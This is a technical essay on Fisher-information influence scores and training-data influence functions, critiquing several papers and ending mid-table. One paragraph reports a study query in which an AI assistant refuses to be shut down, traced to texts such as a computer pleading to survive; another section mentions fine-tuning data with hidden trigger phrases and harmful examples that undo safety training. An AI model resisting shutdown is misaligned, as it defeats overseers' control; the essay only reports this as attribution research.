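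In the one-parameter case, rescaling the parameter so that its value is k times larger divides its gradient by k and its Fisher information by k², and these factors cancel in FI. The theorem also covers replacing a nonzero weight with its logarithm, so FI is the same for additive and proportional perturbations. For the simpler scores, the corresponding choice between the gradient and weight times gradient matters a lot.

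Dai and colleagues state that, of the scores they compare, only FI is invariant to changes of coordinates. This is correct for smooth changes in general, but weight times gradient is also invariant to a change of units.

The theorem guarantees that the score of a whole group stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates within the group. Individual members' scores are guaranteed to stay the same only if each member is converted separately. Suppose we describe changes to a and c with two new coordinates, one that raises both together and one that raises a and lowers c. Each new coordinate has a gradient of −0.4 and a Fisher information of 1.44, which gives an FI of 0.111. The individual scores have changed from 0.667 and 0 to 0.111 each, although the FI of the pair is still 0.667.

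Embedding coordinates can be mixed in this way. If a network next multiplies the embedding by a matrix, one can rotate all the embeddings and undo the rotation in the matrix. The network still computes the same function, but its coordinates now have different scores. The theorem therefore gives no reason to regard one embedding coordinate as more fundamental than a combination of several.

The logarithm isn't defined for a weight of zero, so the equivalence between additive and proportional perturbations fails there. If a weight is written as w = v³, the conversion fails at v = 0, where the gradient and the Fisher information with respect to v are both zero.

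When G is singular, the objective must depend only on the probabilities that enter G. This fails if one computes G over the four answer letters but the objective over the full vocabulary. A weight that raises all four logits equally then changes the objective but not the distribution over the four letters. The true ratio is infinite, but the pseudoinverse gives zero. For larger groups, the pseudoinverse result can depend on the coordinates.

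The theorem concerns the limit of very small perturbations, so deleting one of two unrelated weights with equal FI can have a very different effect from deleting the other.

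## What first-order local influence leaves out

If the objective is minus the log-probability of an answer with probability P, FI can't exceed (1 − P)/P, the odds against that answer, whatever the network's gradients are. At P = 0.6 this ceiling is 0.667, which is what parameters a and b score. A large group of pixels or parameters usually reaches the ceiling, and its FI then depends only on P. Neither Shu and Zhu nor Dai and colleagues mention this limit, but it follows from their definition in a few lines.

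### A single parameter's score is a squared correlation times the odds

Let I equal 1 for the chosen answer c and 0 for all others. Under the model's probabilities, I has mean P and variance P(1 − P). Let j be the parameter's logit sensitivities, with mean m under the same probabilities.

1. The gradient of f is g = −(j_c − m).
2. The covariance of I and j is P j_c − P m, so g = −Cov(I, j)/P.
3. The Fisher information is Var(j).

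Dividing the squared gradient by the Fisher information gives

FI = Cov(I, j)² / (P² Var(j))

The squared correlation between I and j is ρ² = Cov(I, j)² / (P(1 − P) Var(j)). Substituting this in,

FI = ρ² × (1 − P)/P

Because ρ² is between 0 and 1, the odds are an upper bound. The table checks the formula on the example, including parameter d, which affects only the logit of class 2.

| Parameter | Logit sensitivities | ρ² | ρ² × 0.667 | FI from the definition |
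|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| b | (0.01, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| c | (0, 1, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | (0, 1, 0) | 0.643 | 0.429 | 0.429 |

On a single input the odds are the same for every parameter, so ranking parameters by FI means ranking them by ρ². A parameter's ρ² is high if it mostly shifts probability between the chosen answer and all the others together, and low if it mostly shifts probability among the others. This fits Picozzi's deletion experiment, in which a ratio of the same form predicted selectivity well and the size of the effect poorly.

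Correlation ignores scale, so FI does not reflect how strongly a parameter affects the logits. For example, a parameter with the same value as a, 0.5, but with logit sensitivities of (0.01, 0, 0) has the same FI as a, 0.667. Unlike b, this parameter is not just a expressed in different units. Deleting it raises the loss by 0.002, while deleting a raises it by 0.231.

Averaging FI over many inputs weights each input in proportion to its odds, so a parameter gets a high average FI if it is selective for the predicted answer on inputs where the model is unsure.

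### Why large groups reach the ceiling

For each direction in which a group of parameters can move, the logit sensitivities are a weighted sum of the members' sensitivities. The group's FI is the odds multiplied by the largest ρ² over all directions. This largest ρ² is the R² of a linear regression of I on the members' logit sensitivities, which is the share of the variance of I that they can explain together.

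With K answers, the probabilities can change in only K − 1 independent directions. If the group covers all of them, some combination of its members reproduces I exactly, so R² is 1 and FI equals the odds. In the example, c and d together cover both directions, so the pair scores 0.667.

Using the logits themselves as the coordinates gives the same value. Their Fisher matrix is singular, but *Fast nonparametric clustering of structured time-series* (2014) shows that dividing each component of the gradient by the corresponding probability gives the natural gradient without inverting a matrix. In the example, the gradient (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (−0.667, 1, 1), and the dot product of the two vectors is 0.267 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.667. The worst direction lowers the logit of class 1 and raises the other two equally, which has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering the logit of class 1 alone.

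The bound is a special case of the Cramér–Rao inequality, which limits how precise an unbiased estimate can be. *A geometer's view of the the Cramér-Rao bound on estimator variance* (2017) proves that the squared length of a quantity's gradient, measured with the Fisher metric, is at most the variance of any unbiased estimator of that quantity. The indicator I is an unbiased estimator of P with variance P(1 − P). The gradient of f is −1/P times the gradient of P, so its squared length is at most P(1 − P)/P² = (1 − P)/P.

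*The Fisher metric as a metric on the cotangent bundle* (2023) proves that if only some distributions are reachable, the length of a gradient is the smallest length among all its extensions to the full set of distributions. Restricting the perturbation can therefore shorten the gradient but not lengthen it, which explains why smaller groups can score lower.

Choosing another objective does not solve the problem, because whenever the objective depends only on the output probabilities, the FI of a group that covers every direction also depends only on them. If the objective is the difference between the logits of the two leading answers, this FI is 1/P₁ + 1/P₂, where P₁ and P₂ are the answers' probabilities. In the example it is 5.

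### When every score is the same

With two possible answers, the probabilities can move along only one direction. Every parameter with a nonzero gradient then has a ρ² of 1 and gets the same FI on a given input, whether its gradient is 0.00000001 or 1.

FI therefore can't rank parameters on a single prompt when it uses the two classes that Dai and colleagues suggest for toxic language, neutral and offensive tokens. Averaging over prompts produces differences between parameters only because some parameters have a gradient of exactly zero on some prompts. A parameter's average is the sum of the odds on the prompts where its gradient is nonzero, divided by the total number of prompts, regardless of how steep those gradients are.

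In a multiple-choice question with four answers, the answer probabilities can change in three independent directions, and a colour pixel has three values. If changing those values moves the probabilities in three independent directions, the pixel's FI equals the odds, so all such pixels in an image have the same FI. Any contrast in the map must come from pixels with fewer than three independent directions, rounding, the cut-off for small singular values, or a calculation that differs from the formula.

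The same applies to a whole token embedding, which has hundreds of coordinates. With four possible answers, every token's FI normally equals the odds, so FI can't show which word in a question matters most. FI can still differ between single embedding coordinates or between single weights when there are three or more answers.

Anyone using FI can check for this problem by dividing each score by the odds. If the ratios are all close to 1, the ranking reflects numerical error more than the network.

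### Whole images and whole networks

Shu and Zhu tested FI on ResNet50 and DenseNet121 image classifiers that they trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. In several experiments they perturbed all the pixels of an image, or all the weights of a network, at once. Both datasets have ten classes, so a group needs to cover only nine directions. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The weights are an even clearer case, because the last layer usually adds a trainable bias to each logit, and those ten biases alone cover all nine directions.

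The scores in these experiments should therefore equal (1 − P)/P, so P = 1/(1 + FI). The table uses this formula to convert the scores for CIFAR-10 test images back into probabilities, with the predicted label as the chosen answer.

| Percentile of images | ResNet50: FI | Implied P | DenseNet121: FI | Implied P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75th | 0.031 | 0.970 | 0.0018 | 0.998 |
| 90th | 0.343 | 0.745 | 0.097 | 0.912 |
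| 95th | 0.678 | 0.596 | 0.352 | 0.740 |
| 99th | 1.215 | 0.451 | 0.951 | 0.513 |
| Highest | 3.579 | 0.218 | 2.215 | 0.311 |

These look like ordinary confidence levels. The highest DenseNet121 score is for a picture of a dog that the network labels as a bird, presumably with a probability of about 0.31.

The published numbers are also consistent with the bound in other ways. With ten classes, the predicted label always has a probability of at least 0.1, so its FI can't exceed 9, and no score in the table does. When FI is computed for the correct label instead, it can exceed 9, but only for images that the network gets wrong. Shu and Zhu found several scores above 10 in that setting. For two images, they give both the predicted label's probability and the FI of a single pixel. The bounds at those probabilities are 0.970 and 1.000, and the pixels' FI scores are 0.968 and 0.988.

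A direct test would compare 1/P − 1 with the score for each image. Shu and Zhu's published code has a separate script for each experiment, so this would only require printing the two values side by side.

To find odd training images, Shu and Zhu computed the FI of each training image with the correct label as the chosen answer. Since f = −log P, the odds against that label are exp(f) − 1, so ranking images by FI is the same as ranking them by training loss, which takes one forward pass and no gradients. The five highest-scoring images for each network and dataset were mostly hard to recognise even for people, as one would expect of the images with the highest loss.

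They also made artificial outliers by overlapping two MNIST digits and choosing one of the two labels at random. After adding 2,700 of these to the training set and training for another 50 epochs, they tried to find them among 54,000 ordinary images. FI and the Jacobian norm had almost the same ROC curves, which plot the share of outliers found against the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged. FI had clearly higher precision, the share of flagged images that are outliers.

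This is reasonable evidence that loss is better than the gradient norm at finding such images, but not evidence for the geometry, because sorting by loss would give the same curves as FI. The test also suits a measure based on loss. When the label is picked at random, with equal odds, from two visible digits, the best possible prediction is 50 percent for each, so its FI is 1.

**Comparing architectures.** Shu and Zhu describe the patterns from perturbing all the weights as quite similar to those from perturbing the pixels. The identity implies they should be the same, since both scores equal the odds against the correct label. Shu and Zhu then scored each layer separately, found stable patterns across the layers, and concluded that the architectures did not appear to need changes. But any layer that can move the logits in nine directions gets the same score as the whole network, so the experiment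 could hardly have found a fragile layer even if there was one.

**Choosing a model.** Shu and Zhu recommend choosing a network with low FI values that are similar on training and test images, so they prefer DenseNet121. This choice may well be right, because DenseNet121 is also the more accurate of the two networks on CIFAR-10, at 91.2 percent against 88.7 percent, but lower FI only means that a network is more confident.

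Confidence is easy to change without changing how a network reacts to noise. Doubling every logit turns the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (0.783, 0.196, 0.022) and lowers the ceiling from 0.667 to 0.278. The network still predicts the same class for every image, and an attacker needs the same pixel changes to alter a prediction.

### Selecting vulnerable images by FI

In *mFI-PSO*, Shu, Shi and colleagues (2020) used whole-image FI to select images for adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the pixels that make a classifier give the wrong answer. From the images that a ResNet32 network classified correctly, they selected those with an FI of at least 0.2, 0.1 or 0.01. If FI equals the odds against the correct label, the network gave that label a probability of at most 0.83, 0.91 or 0.99 on these images. Attacks succeeded more often on the sets with higher thresholds, as expected,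 because the network's confidence on those images was already lower.

Their procedure also requires the attacker's target class, normally the second most probable one, to have a probability of at least 0.2. The correct label can then have a probability of at most 0.8, so the odds are at least 0.25 and all three thresholds should select the same images. Yet they select 229, 385 and 1,008 CIFAR-10 test images. Either the 0.2 requirement was not applied in these counts, or the computed FI is lower than the odds for many images.

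Shu and colleagues also trained the network further on its own adversarial images. The number of correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images with an FI of at least 0.01 fell from 1,008 to 441, and they present this as a sign of better defence. By the identity, the drop means that the network became more than 99 percent sure of more images. Their attack still succeeded on 98.9 percent of those 441.

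Another of their tests is more convincing because it measures resistance by attacking the network, which doesn't depend on what FI means. They attacked the images that had been above the threshold for the original network and that the retrained network classified correctly. The success rate was 45.5 percent, compared with 61 to 65 percent for networks retrained on images from five other attacks.

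### The case for normalising

Dividing by the Fisher information is meant to keep arbitrary units from affecting a ranking, which is a good reason to do it. Besides layers on different scales, Shu and Zhu give the example of perturbing an image and the weights together. Without the division, the image's share of the total depends on whether the software stores pixels from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. By their formula, larger pixel values make the gradient smaller and so reduce the image's contribution, although they write that larger values exaggerate it.

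FI removes the effect of units, which makes comparisons between layers fair. But if each layer can move the logits in every direction, all the layers get the same FI, so it can't distinguish between them.

An alternative for single weights is to multiply the Fisher information by the square of the weight, which removes the dependence on units but preserves differences in strength. Half of this product is the second-order estimate of the KL divergence caused by deleting the weight. The product is 0.06 for both a and b, 0.048 for c, and 0.000006 for the parameter a hundred times weaker than a. Like weight times gradient, it is zero when the weight is zero.

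Dai and colleagues argue that FI takes every answer into account, and support this with their example of a confident model (P = 0.9) and an unsure one (P = 0.3).

A weight that affects only the predicted answer's logit, with a sensitivity of 1, has an FI of 0.11 in the confident model and 2.33 in the unsure one, a ratio of 21. All of this difference comes from the odds, because ρ² is 1 in both cases. The squared gradient differs even more between the two models, going from 0.01 to 0.49, a ratio of 49.

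The probabilities of the other answers affect only ρ², and for a whole image or network they have no effect. For example, the whole-image FI is 1.5 for both (0.4, 0.39, 0.11, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). But changing the prediction takes an increase of about 0.025 in the second answer's logit in the first case and 0.69 in the second, about 27 times as much. The gap between the two leading logits does differ between the two cases.

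### Which changes of coordinates matter

Changing the units of one weight is the simplest way to rewrite a network without changing what it computes. In a network with rectified linear units (ReLUs), one can also multiply a hidden unit's bias and all its incoming weights by 10 and divide all its outgoing weights by 10. The unit's output is then 10 times larger, but the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase.

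Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes. But the gradients of the incoming weights become 10 times smaller and those of the outgoing weights 10 times larger. Their Fisher information becomes 100 times smaller and 100 times larger, respectively. With a psuitable factor, one can therefore move any weight with a nonzero gradient to the top of a gradient or Fisher ranking. Weight times gradient and first-order influence (FI) don't change, because the factors cancel.

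Rotation is harder to deal with. In a transformer, each layer reads from and adds to a shared vector of activations, the residual stream. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, explains when one can rotate this vector and undo the rotation in the neighbouring weights:

- With RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square, any rotation works once the layer's scale factors have been absorbed into the neighbouring weights.
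- With LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, the rotation must leave the direction of the mean unchanged.

This is more than a theoretical possibility. The compression methods QuaRot and SpinQuant already apply such rotations to language models.

Karasan tested how much rotations that leave a model's outputs unchanged affect a measurement that depends on the choice of axes. The measurement estimates how many components of a model's activations stand out from a shuffled version of the same data, and the study uses it to decide whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. Across five models and three subject areas, rotation changed a median of 26 percent of these decisions. Repeating the measurement with another random seed changed none of 1,200 decisions. Measurements that don't depend on the choice of axes stayed the same under rotation and distinguished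 the texts about equally well.

The experiment concerns activations, but we can calculate the effect for gradient scores. Suppose two embedding coordinates have the logit sensitivities of a and d. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, each new coordinate is an equal mixture of the old ones, up to sign.

| | Gradient | Fisher information | FI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate before | −0.4 | 0.24 | 0.667 |
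| Second coordinate before | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.429 |
| First coordinate after | −0.071 | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| Second coordinate after | −0.495 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

All three scores now rank the second coordinate first. No other formula could avoid this problem. A rotation by 90 degrees makes the first coordinate do what the second one did, apart from a sign, so a score that rotations never changed would have to be equal for both. Scores can move with their coordinates when the units of a layer are renumbered, but not after a rotation by 45 degrees, because no new coordinate then corresponds to a single old one.

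Dai and colleagues state that FI is unaffected by "scaling and spinning". For rotations, however, the invariance theorem guarantees this only for whole groups of coordinates, not for the single embedding coordinates that they rank in their experiments.

| Score | Other units for one weight | ReLU rescaling | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Weight × gradient | Same | Same | Changes |
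| Fisher diagonal | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Squared weight × Fisher information | Same | Same | Changes |
| FI of one parameter | Same | Same | Changes |
| Gradient norm of a whole group | Changes | Changes | Same |
| FI of a whole group | Same | Same | Same |

The gradient norm may be more useful than FI for a token's whole embedding, because it does not change under rotation and can differ between tokens. FI normally has the same value, the odds, for every token.

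Some coordinates aren't arbitrary. The image determines what each pixel is. A hidden unit with a ReLU is also fixed, because applying a ReLU and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. A weight from the residual stream into such a unit is only partly well defined, because the unit is fixed but the stream coordinate is arbitrary. Summing the squared gradients of all the weights from the stream into one unit gives a score that doesn't change when the stream is rotated.

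The perturbation also affects whether a score's dependence on coordinates is a fault. Zeroing or rounding weights operates in the coordinates the software uses to store them, and the same operation would do different damage if the model were rotated first. A score meant to predict that damage should therefore depend on the coordinates too.

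## Influence functions: the same algebra, a different question

FI measures the effect of changing a trained model's weights or input. An influence function estimates how the model would differ if one training example had been weighted slightly more or less. Both formulas put the inverse of a curvature matrix between two gradients, so they are easy to confuse.

### Deriving the influence of one training example

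Suppose training has found parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over N examples:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one example, z_m, a small extra weight ε and retrain. The new parameters θ(ε) minimise J(θ) + εL(z_m, θ).

1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z_m, θ(ε)) = 0 for every small ε.
2. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to 0. The result is H dθ/dε + ∇L(z_m, θ*) = 0, where H is the Hessian of J at θ*.
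3. Solve for the change in the parameters: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z_m, θ*).
4. Multiply by the gradient of the objective f to get the rate at which f changes.

The influence of z_m on f is therefore

I(z_m, f) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*)

Adding a second copy of z_m means setting ε to 1/N, so f changes by about I/N. Deleting the example means setting ε to −1/N, so f changes by about −I/N. If f is a loss, a negative influence means that the example helps reduce it.

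The formula is easy to check on a model with no input. Suppose the model has three logits, one fixed at zero, and is trained on 1,000 labels, of which 600 are class 1, 300 are class 2 and 100 are class 3. At the minimum, its probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The influence of a class 3 example on the loss for class 3 is −9, so the formula predicts that adding one will lower that loss by 0.00900. Retraining with the added example gives class 3 a probability of 101/1001, which lowers the loss by 0.00895. With only 10 labels in the same proportions, the formula predicts a fall of 0.90, but the actual fall is 0.60, because adding one example to ten is too large a change for a first-order estimate.

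The derivation also assumes that the minimum is unique, that training has reached it, and that H is invertible. Large neural networks usually violate all three assumptions.

### From robust statistics to large language models

Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in robust statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Cook's local influence, the ancestor of FI, also covers reweighting data points and refitting the model, so the two traditions were closely related from the start.

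The main practical difficulty is the size of H, which has one row and one column for every parameter. Koh and Liang avoided building it by using LiSSA, an iterative method that needs only products of H with a vector. LiSSA can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They replaced H with G + λI, where G is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. Adding λI, which is called damping, guarantees that the matrix is invertible. With this replacement, the formula instead approximates the effect of giving an example more weight while penalising changes to the network's outputs and parameters, starting from wherever training stopped.

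They then approximated G layer by layer with a method called EK-FAC. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, the exact matrix has MP rows. EK-FAC approximates it using two much smaller matrices, one with about M rows that describes the layer's inputs and one with about P rows that describes the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a matrix of about 280 trillion entries with two of about 17 million each, plus a correction of about 17 million entries.

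Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the damped target rather than full retraining. EK-FAC matched the target about as well as LiSSA and better than a plain product of gradients, which uses no curvature matrix. This is good evidence that the approximation is accurate, but it doesn't show how well the damped target predicts the effect of retraining.

One of their queries was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared short strings with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. No single text had a large effect. Across the eight queries whose distributions they plotted, no training sequence had an estimated influence above 1. An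 influence of 1 would mean that adding one copy of the sequence to the training data multiplies the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7.

### How influence functions differ from FI

| | FI | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Weights or input of the finished model | Weight of one training example |
| Retraining | None | Estimated, not carried out |
| First gradient | Objective | Objective |
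| Matrix to invert | Fisher matrix for one input | Hessian of the average training loss |
| Second gradient | Objective again | Loss on the training example |
| Sign | Never negative | Positive or negative |
| What it ranks | Parameters, pixels or embedding coordinates | Training examples |

Influence functions also require more access than FI, which needs only the finished model and its gradients. The standard influence-function formula needs the training data, the gradient of the objective, the gradient of the loss on every candidate training example, and a curvature matrix normally computed by differentiating the network. These requirements conflict with Dai and colleagues' suggestion that influence functions suit models whose gradients are unavailable.

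Some other ways of tracing outputs to training data don't require gradients. A keyword search uses only the texts, and comparing the model's internal activations on two texts requires only forward passes. Neither is an influence function in the sense derived above.

### Self-influence: FI with an averaged metric

The two formulas come closest when the objective is the loss on the training example itself. Both gradients are then the same. Dropping the minus sign and using the Fisher matrix averaged over the training inputs, F̄, in place of H gives the example's self-influence:

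S(z) = ∇L(z)ᵀ F̄⁺ ∇L(z)

This is the formula for FI, except that F̄ replaces the Fisher matrix for the single input. S(z)/N estimates how much the loss on an example would fall if the training set contained one more copy of that example.

For a single parameter, self-influence equals FI times the ratio of the parameter's Fisher information on this input to its average Fisher information over all inputs. It therefore depends on how strongly the parameter affects the output on this input compared with other inputs, a comparison FI does not include. The table shows this for parameter a, with a squared gradient of 0.16 on one example out of 100, assuming the same output probabilities on every input.

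| Parameter a's effect on the other 99 inputs | Average Fisher information | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.24 | 0.667 |
| None | 0.0024 | 66.7 |
| Ten times as strong | 23.8 | 0.0067 |

In the second row, self-influence is a hundred times the odds against the answer, so the upper bound on FI does not apply to it. A looser bound follows from the fact that F̄ is an average of N positive semidefinite matrices, and so is at least 1/N times the matrix for any one example. Self-influence can therefore reach, but not exceed, N times the odds. The predicted fall in an example's loss from adding one copy of it is its self-influence divided by N, which is at most the odds.

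In the model with no input, every example has the same Fisher matrix, so averaging over examples doesn't change it. An example's self-influence then exactly equals the odds against its class: 0.667 for class 1, 2.33 for class 2 and 9 for class 3.

Whole-network FI usually depends only on the label's probability, but self-influence also depends on how unusual an example's gradient is, so two images with the same loss can have very different self-influences. If many similar images pull the weights in the same direction, another copy makes little difference, whereas the network may have to fit a one-off image with almost no help from the others. Self-influence is therefore more informative than whole-network FI for finding odd or memorised training examples, but it requires a pass over the data and an approximate inverse of a huge matrix.

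Without damping, a change of units cancels out of self-influence, just as it does in FI, but with damping it no longer cancels. Suppose a model has a single parameter, which can be written as a or, in different units, as b. If λ is 0.024, a tenth of the average Fisher information of a, the damped self-influence is 0.606 for a and 0.0007 for b. Grosse and colleagues set λ separately for each layer, at a tenth of the layer's average curvature. This largely corrects for differences in scale between layers but not within them.

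### When Fisher information can replace the Hessian

Replacing H with F̄ is safest when the two are nearly equal, which happens when the logits are almost linear in the parameters or the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. The replacement also helps when training stopped before reaching a minimum, because H can then have negative eigenvalues.

*The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (Lev and Wilson, 2024) bounds the error that this substitution adds. The bound has a term that grows with the training error. It also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount. Neural-network losses don't satisfy this assumption, so the evidence for using the method on neural networks has to come from experiments.

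Multiplying the Fisher matrix by a vector takes about as much computation as three evaluations of the model, compared with four for the Hessian. In practice, Lev and Wilson found a larger difference when they used influence estimates to approximate cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of its training. Their network predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, and they estimated the effect of removing 6,000 people at a time, about 20 percent of the training set. The Fisher version took about half as long as the Hessian version. It also followed the true test loss as training went on, while the Hessian version gave invalid values.

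The network in that comparison had 30,000 hidden units and almost no weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Lev and Wilson expected these choices to make its Hessian close to singular, so the test was a hard one for the Hessian version. The result is good evidence that the Fisher version is more stable in such cases, but the gap may be smaller for a network with more regularisation.

They also traced the predictions of two image classifiers, one of them a ResNet18, on pictures of planes and cars from CIFAR-10. For the 30 test images with the highest loss, the Hessian and Fisher versions identified the same influential training images. The largest difference between their scores was less than 20 percent of the highest influence. This shows that the Fisher matrix is a reasonable substitute for the Hessian, but if influence functions predict retraining badly, both versions will too.

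These results don't cover the empirical Fisher. TrackStar, a recent method for language models, builds its curvature matrix from products of compressed loss gradients, so that matrix is closer to the empirical Fisher.

### Influence on one component of a network

The layer-by-layer approximation omits the curvature matrix's entries linking different layers, so the total influence is a sum with one term per layer. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread roughly evenly across layers on average. The middle layers accounted for more abstract connections between texts, while the first and last layers accounted for connections closer to the exact wording.

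Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, restrict the calculation to one component, such as a single attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. If s denotes the component's parameters, the score is

I_s(z) = −∇_s L(z)ᵀ H_s⁻¹ ∇_s f

H_s is the block of the curvature matrix for those parameters, approximated with EK-FAC. Inverting only this block is equivalent to freezing the rest of the network and letting only the component's parameters adjust to the extra weight on z. The objective f also changes, from the loss on an answer to a measure of how well the component performs its function.

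Chen and colleagues applied this mainly to induction heads, which help a model continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". For four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, they scored all the training data from the period in which these heads form. They then repeated that stretch of training with up to 10 percent of the samples removed or duplicated.

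Removing the highest-scoring samples delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating them sped it up. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Retraining tests the prediction, so this is stronger evidence than a list of plausible-looking texts. It shows that the scores identify useful groups of samples, though it doesn't test the estimated effect of any single sample.

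The selected samples had more effect on when the heads formed than on whether they formed. After either intervention, the heads eventually reached similar strengths. They continued to develop even when Chen and colleagues masked 95 percent of the samples in the window.

Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless characters. Chen and colleagues used a language model to extract patterns from the top 2,000 samples for the smallest model and write programs that generate similar text. They added this text to the training data of all four models.

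| Model | Induction score without synthetic text | With synthetic text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

Patterns from the 160-million-parameter model's own top samples raised its score by only 2.6 percent, less than patterns from the smallest model's top samples did. The gains in the table are weaker evidence for the influence scores than the retraining experiment, because repetitive text is an obvious choice for teaching a model to continue repetitions.

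Component-restricted influence doesn't identify which component matters. Chen and colleagues first located the induction heads using a separate measure of behaviour. The formula also leaves out indirect effects, because it holds the rest of the network fixed. For example, a sample may help an induction head by improving an earlier head that the induction head depends on.

### Negative results on fine-tuned language models

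In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training data contained known groups, such as harmful instructions or examples of one grammar exercise. For each test prompt, they checked whether the training example with the highest influence came from the matching group.

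They compared two influence methods, LiSSA and DataInf, with a plain product of gradients and with representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on the two texts. The table gives the accuracy for Llama 2 in percent.

| Task | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
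| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Same emotion, out of 5 | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Same grammar exercise, out of 10 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Same type of arithmetic, out of 10 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Same hidden trigger phrase, out of 5 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

In the second row, LiSSA did worse than random choice, selecting a harmful example only 0.3 percent of the time when chance would give 8 percent. In one case, both LiSSA and the gradient product traced a set of instructions for insider trading to an explanation of linear regression. This may happen because a few examples have very large gradients and so rank highly for every prompt. Other researchers rescale all gradients to the same length to prevent this.

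Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failures.

**Approximation error.** They argue that the Hessian has low rank in such a model, so its damped inverse is close to 1/λ times the identity matrix and the influence function reduces to a product of gradients. LiSSA and the gradient product give nearly identical scores, which supports this conclusion, but low rank alone doesn't explain it. The loss gradients of training examples lie in the few directions where the Gauss–Newton matrix is nonzero, so the approximation has to hold in those directions. If the curvature there is 10 and λ is 0.1, the damped inverse is about 0.099, while 1/λ is 10. The curvature matrix drops out only if λ is much larger than the curvature in those directions, in which case a smaller λ might help.

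**Uncertain convergence.** The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, but fine-tuning usually stops earlier. Li and colleagues computed the scores at several points during fine-tuning. The accuracy of the influence methods was low and unstable throughout, while representation similarity consistently did well. This explanation is a stronger objection to the original formula than to the damped version Grosse and colleagues use, which doesn't require a minimum.

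Fine-tuning Llama 2 moved its parameters a distance of 0.13 whether the data was harmless or harmful. The success rate of harmful requests changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and by 90.71 points with the harmful data. Li and colleagues conclude that influence functions have the wrong definition, because they measure changes in parameters rather than in behaviour.

This is the least convincing of the three explanations. The length of a parameter change is a poor guide to its effect on the output, but an influence function also accounts for the change's direction, because it multiplies the change by the gradient of the objective. The experiment does suggest another problem, because a change large enough to undo a model's safety training may be too large for a first-order estimate.

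The tests also rely on the assumption that examples from the matching group are the most influential, which need not be true of individual examples. If 20 harmful examples all train the same behavior, deleting one may change almost nothing. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples that each method selected. On the emotion and grammar tasks, the examples chosen by representation similarity gave better models, which supports using it to select data for those tasks. On arithmetic, the examples chosen by each method worked about as well as the full dataset.

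### Replacing the inverse Hessian with a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting a curvature matrix at all. They start from the trained weights and take many noisy training steps, with a penalty that keeps the weights close to where they started. At each step they record the losses on the training examples and the queries. The influence of example z on objective f is then

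BIF(z, f) = −Cov(L(z, w), f(w))

The covariance is over the sampled weights w. If two examples' losses tend to rise and fall together, more training on one example should lower the loss on the other.

The covariance can replace the inverse because the sampled weights vary less in directions where the loss curves sharply and more in directions where it is nearly flat. Near a minimum, their covariance matrix is approximately (H + γI)⁻¹, where H is now the Hessian of the summed loss and γ is the strength of the penalty. To leading order, the covariance of the two losses is therefore the first gradient times this inverse times the second, which is the damped influence function. The exact covariance also includes higher-order effects.

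This seems to address the first two of Li and colleagues' explanations, since there is no inverse to approximate and the definition works at any point in training. Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining models on 100 random subsets of the data and correlating the predicted losses with the actual ones. On CIFAR-10, the new method did about as well as EK-FAC, and both did better than the gradient product.

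The results were much weaker for a 14-million-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text:

| Method | Correlation with retraining | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
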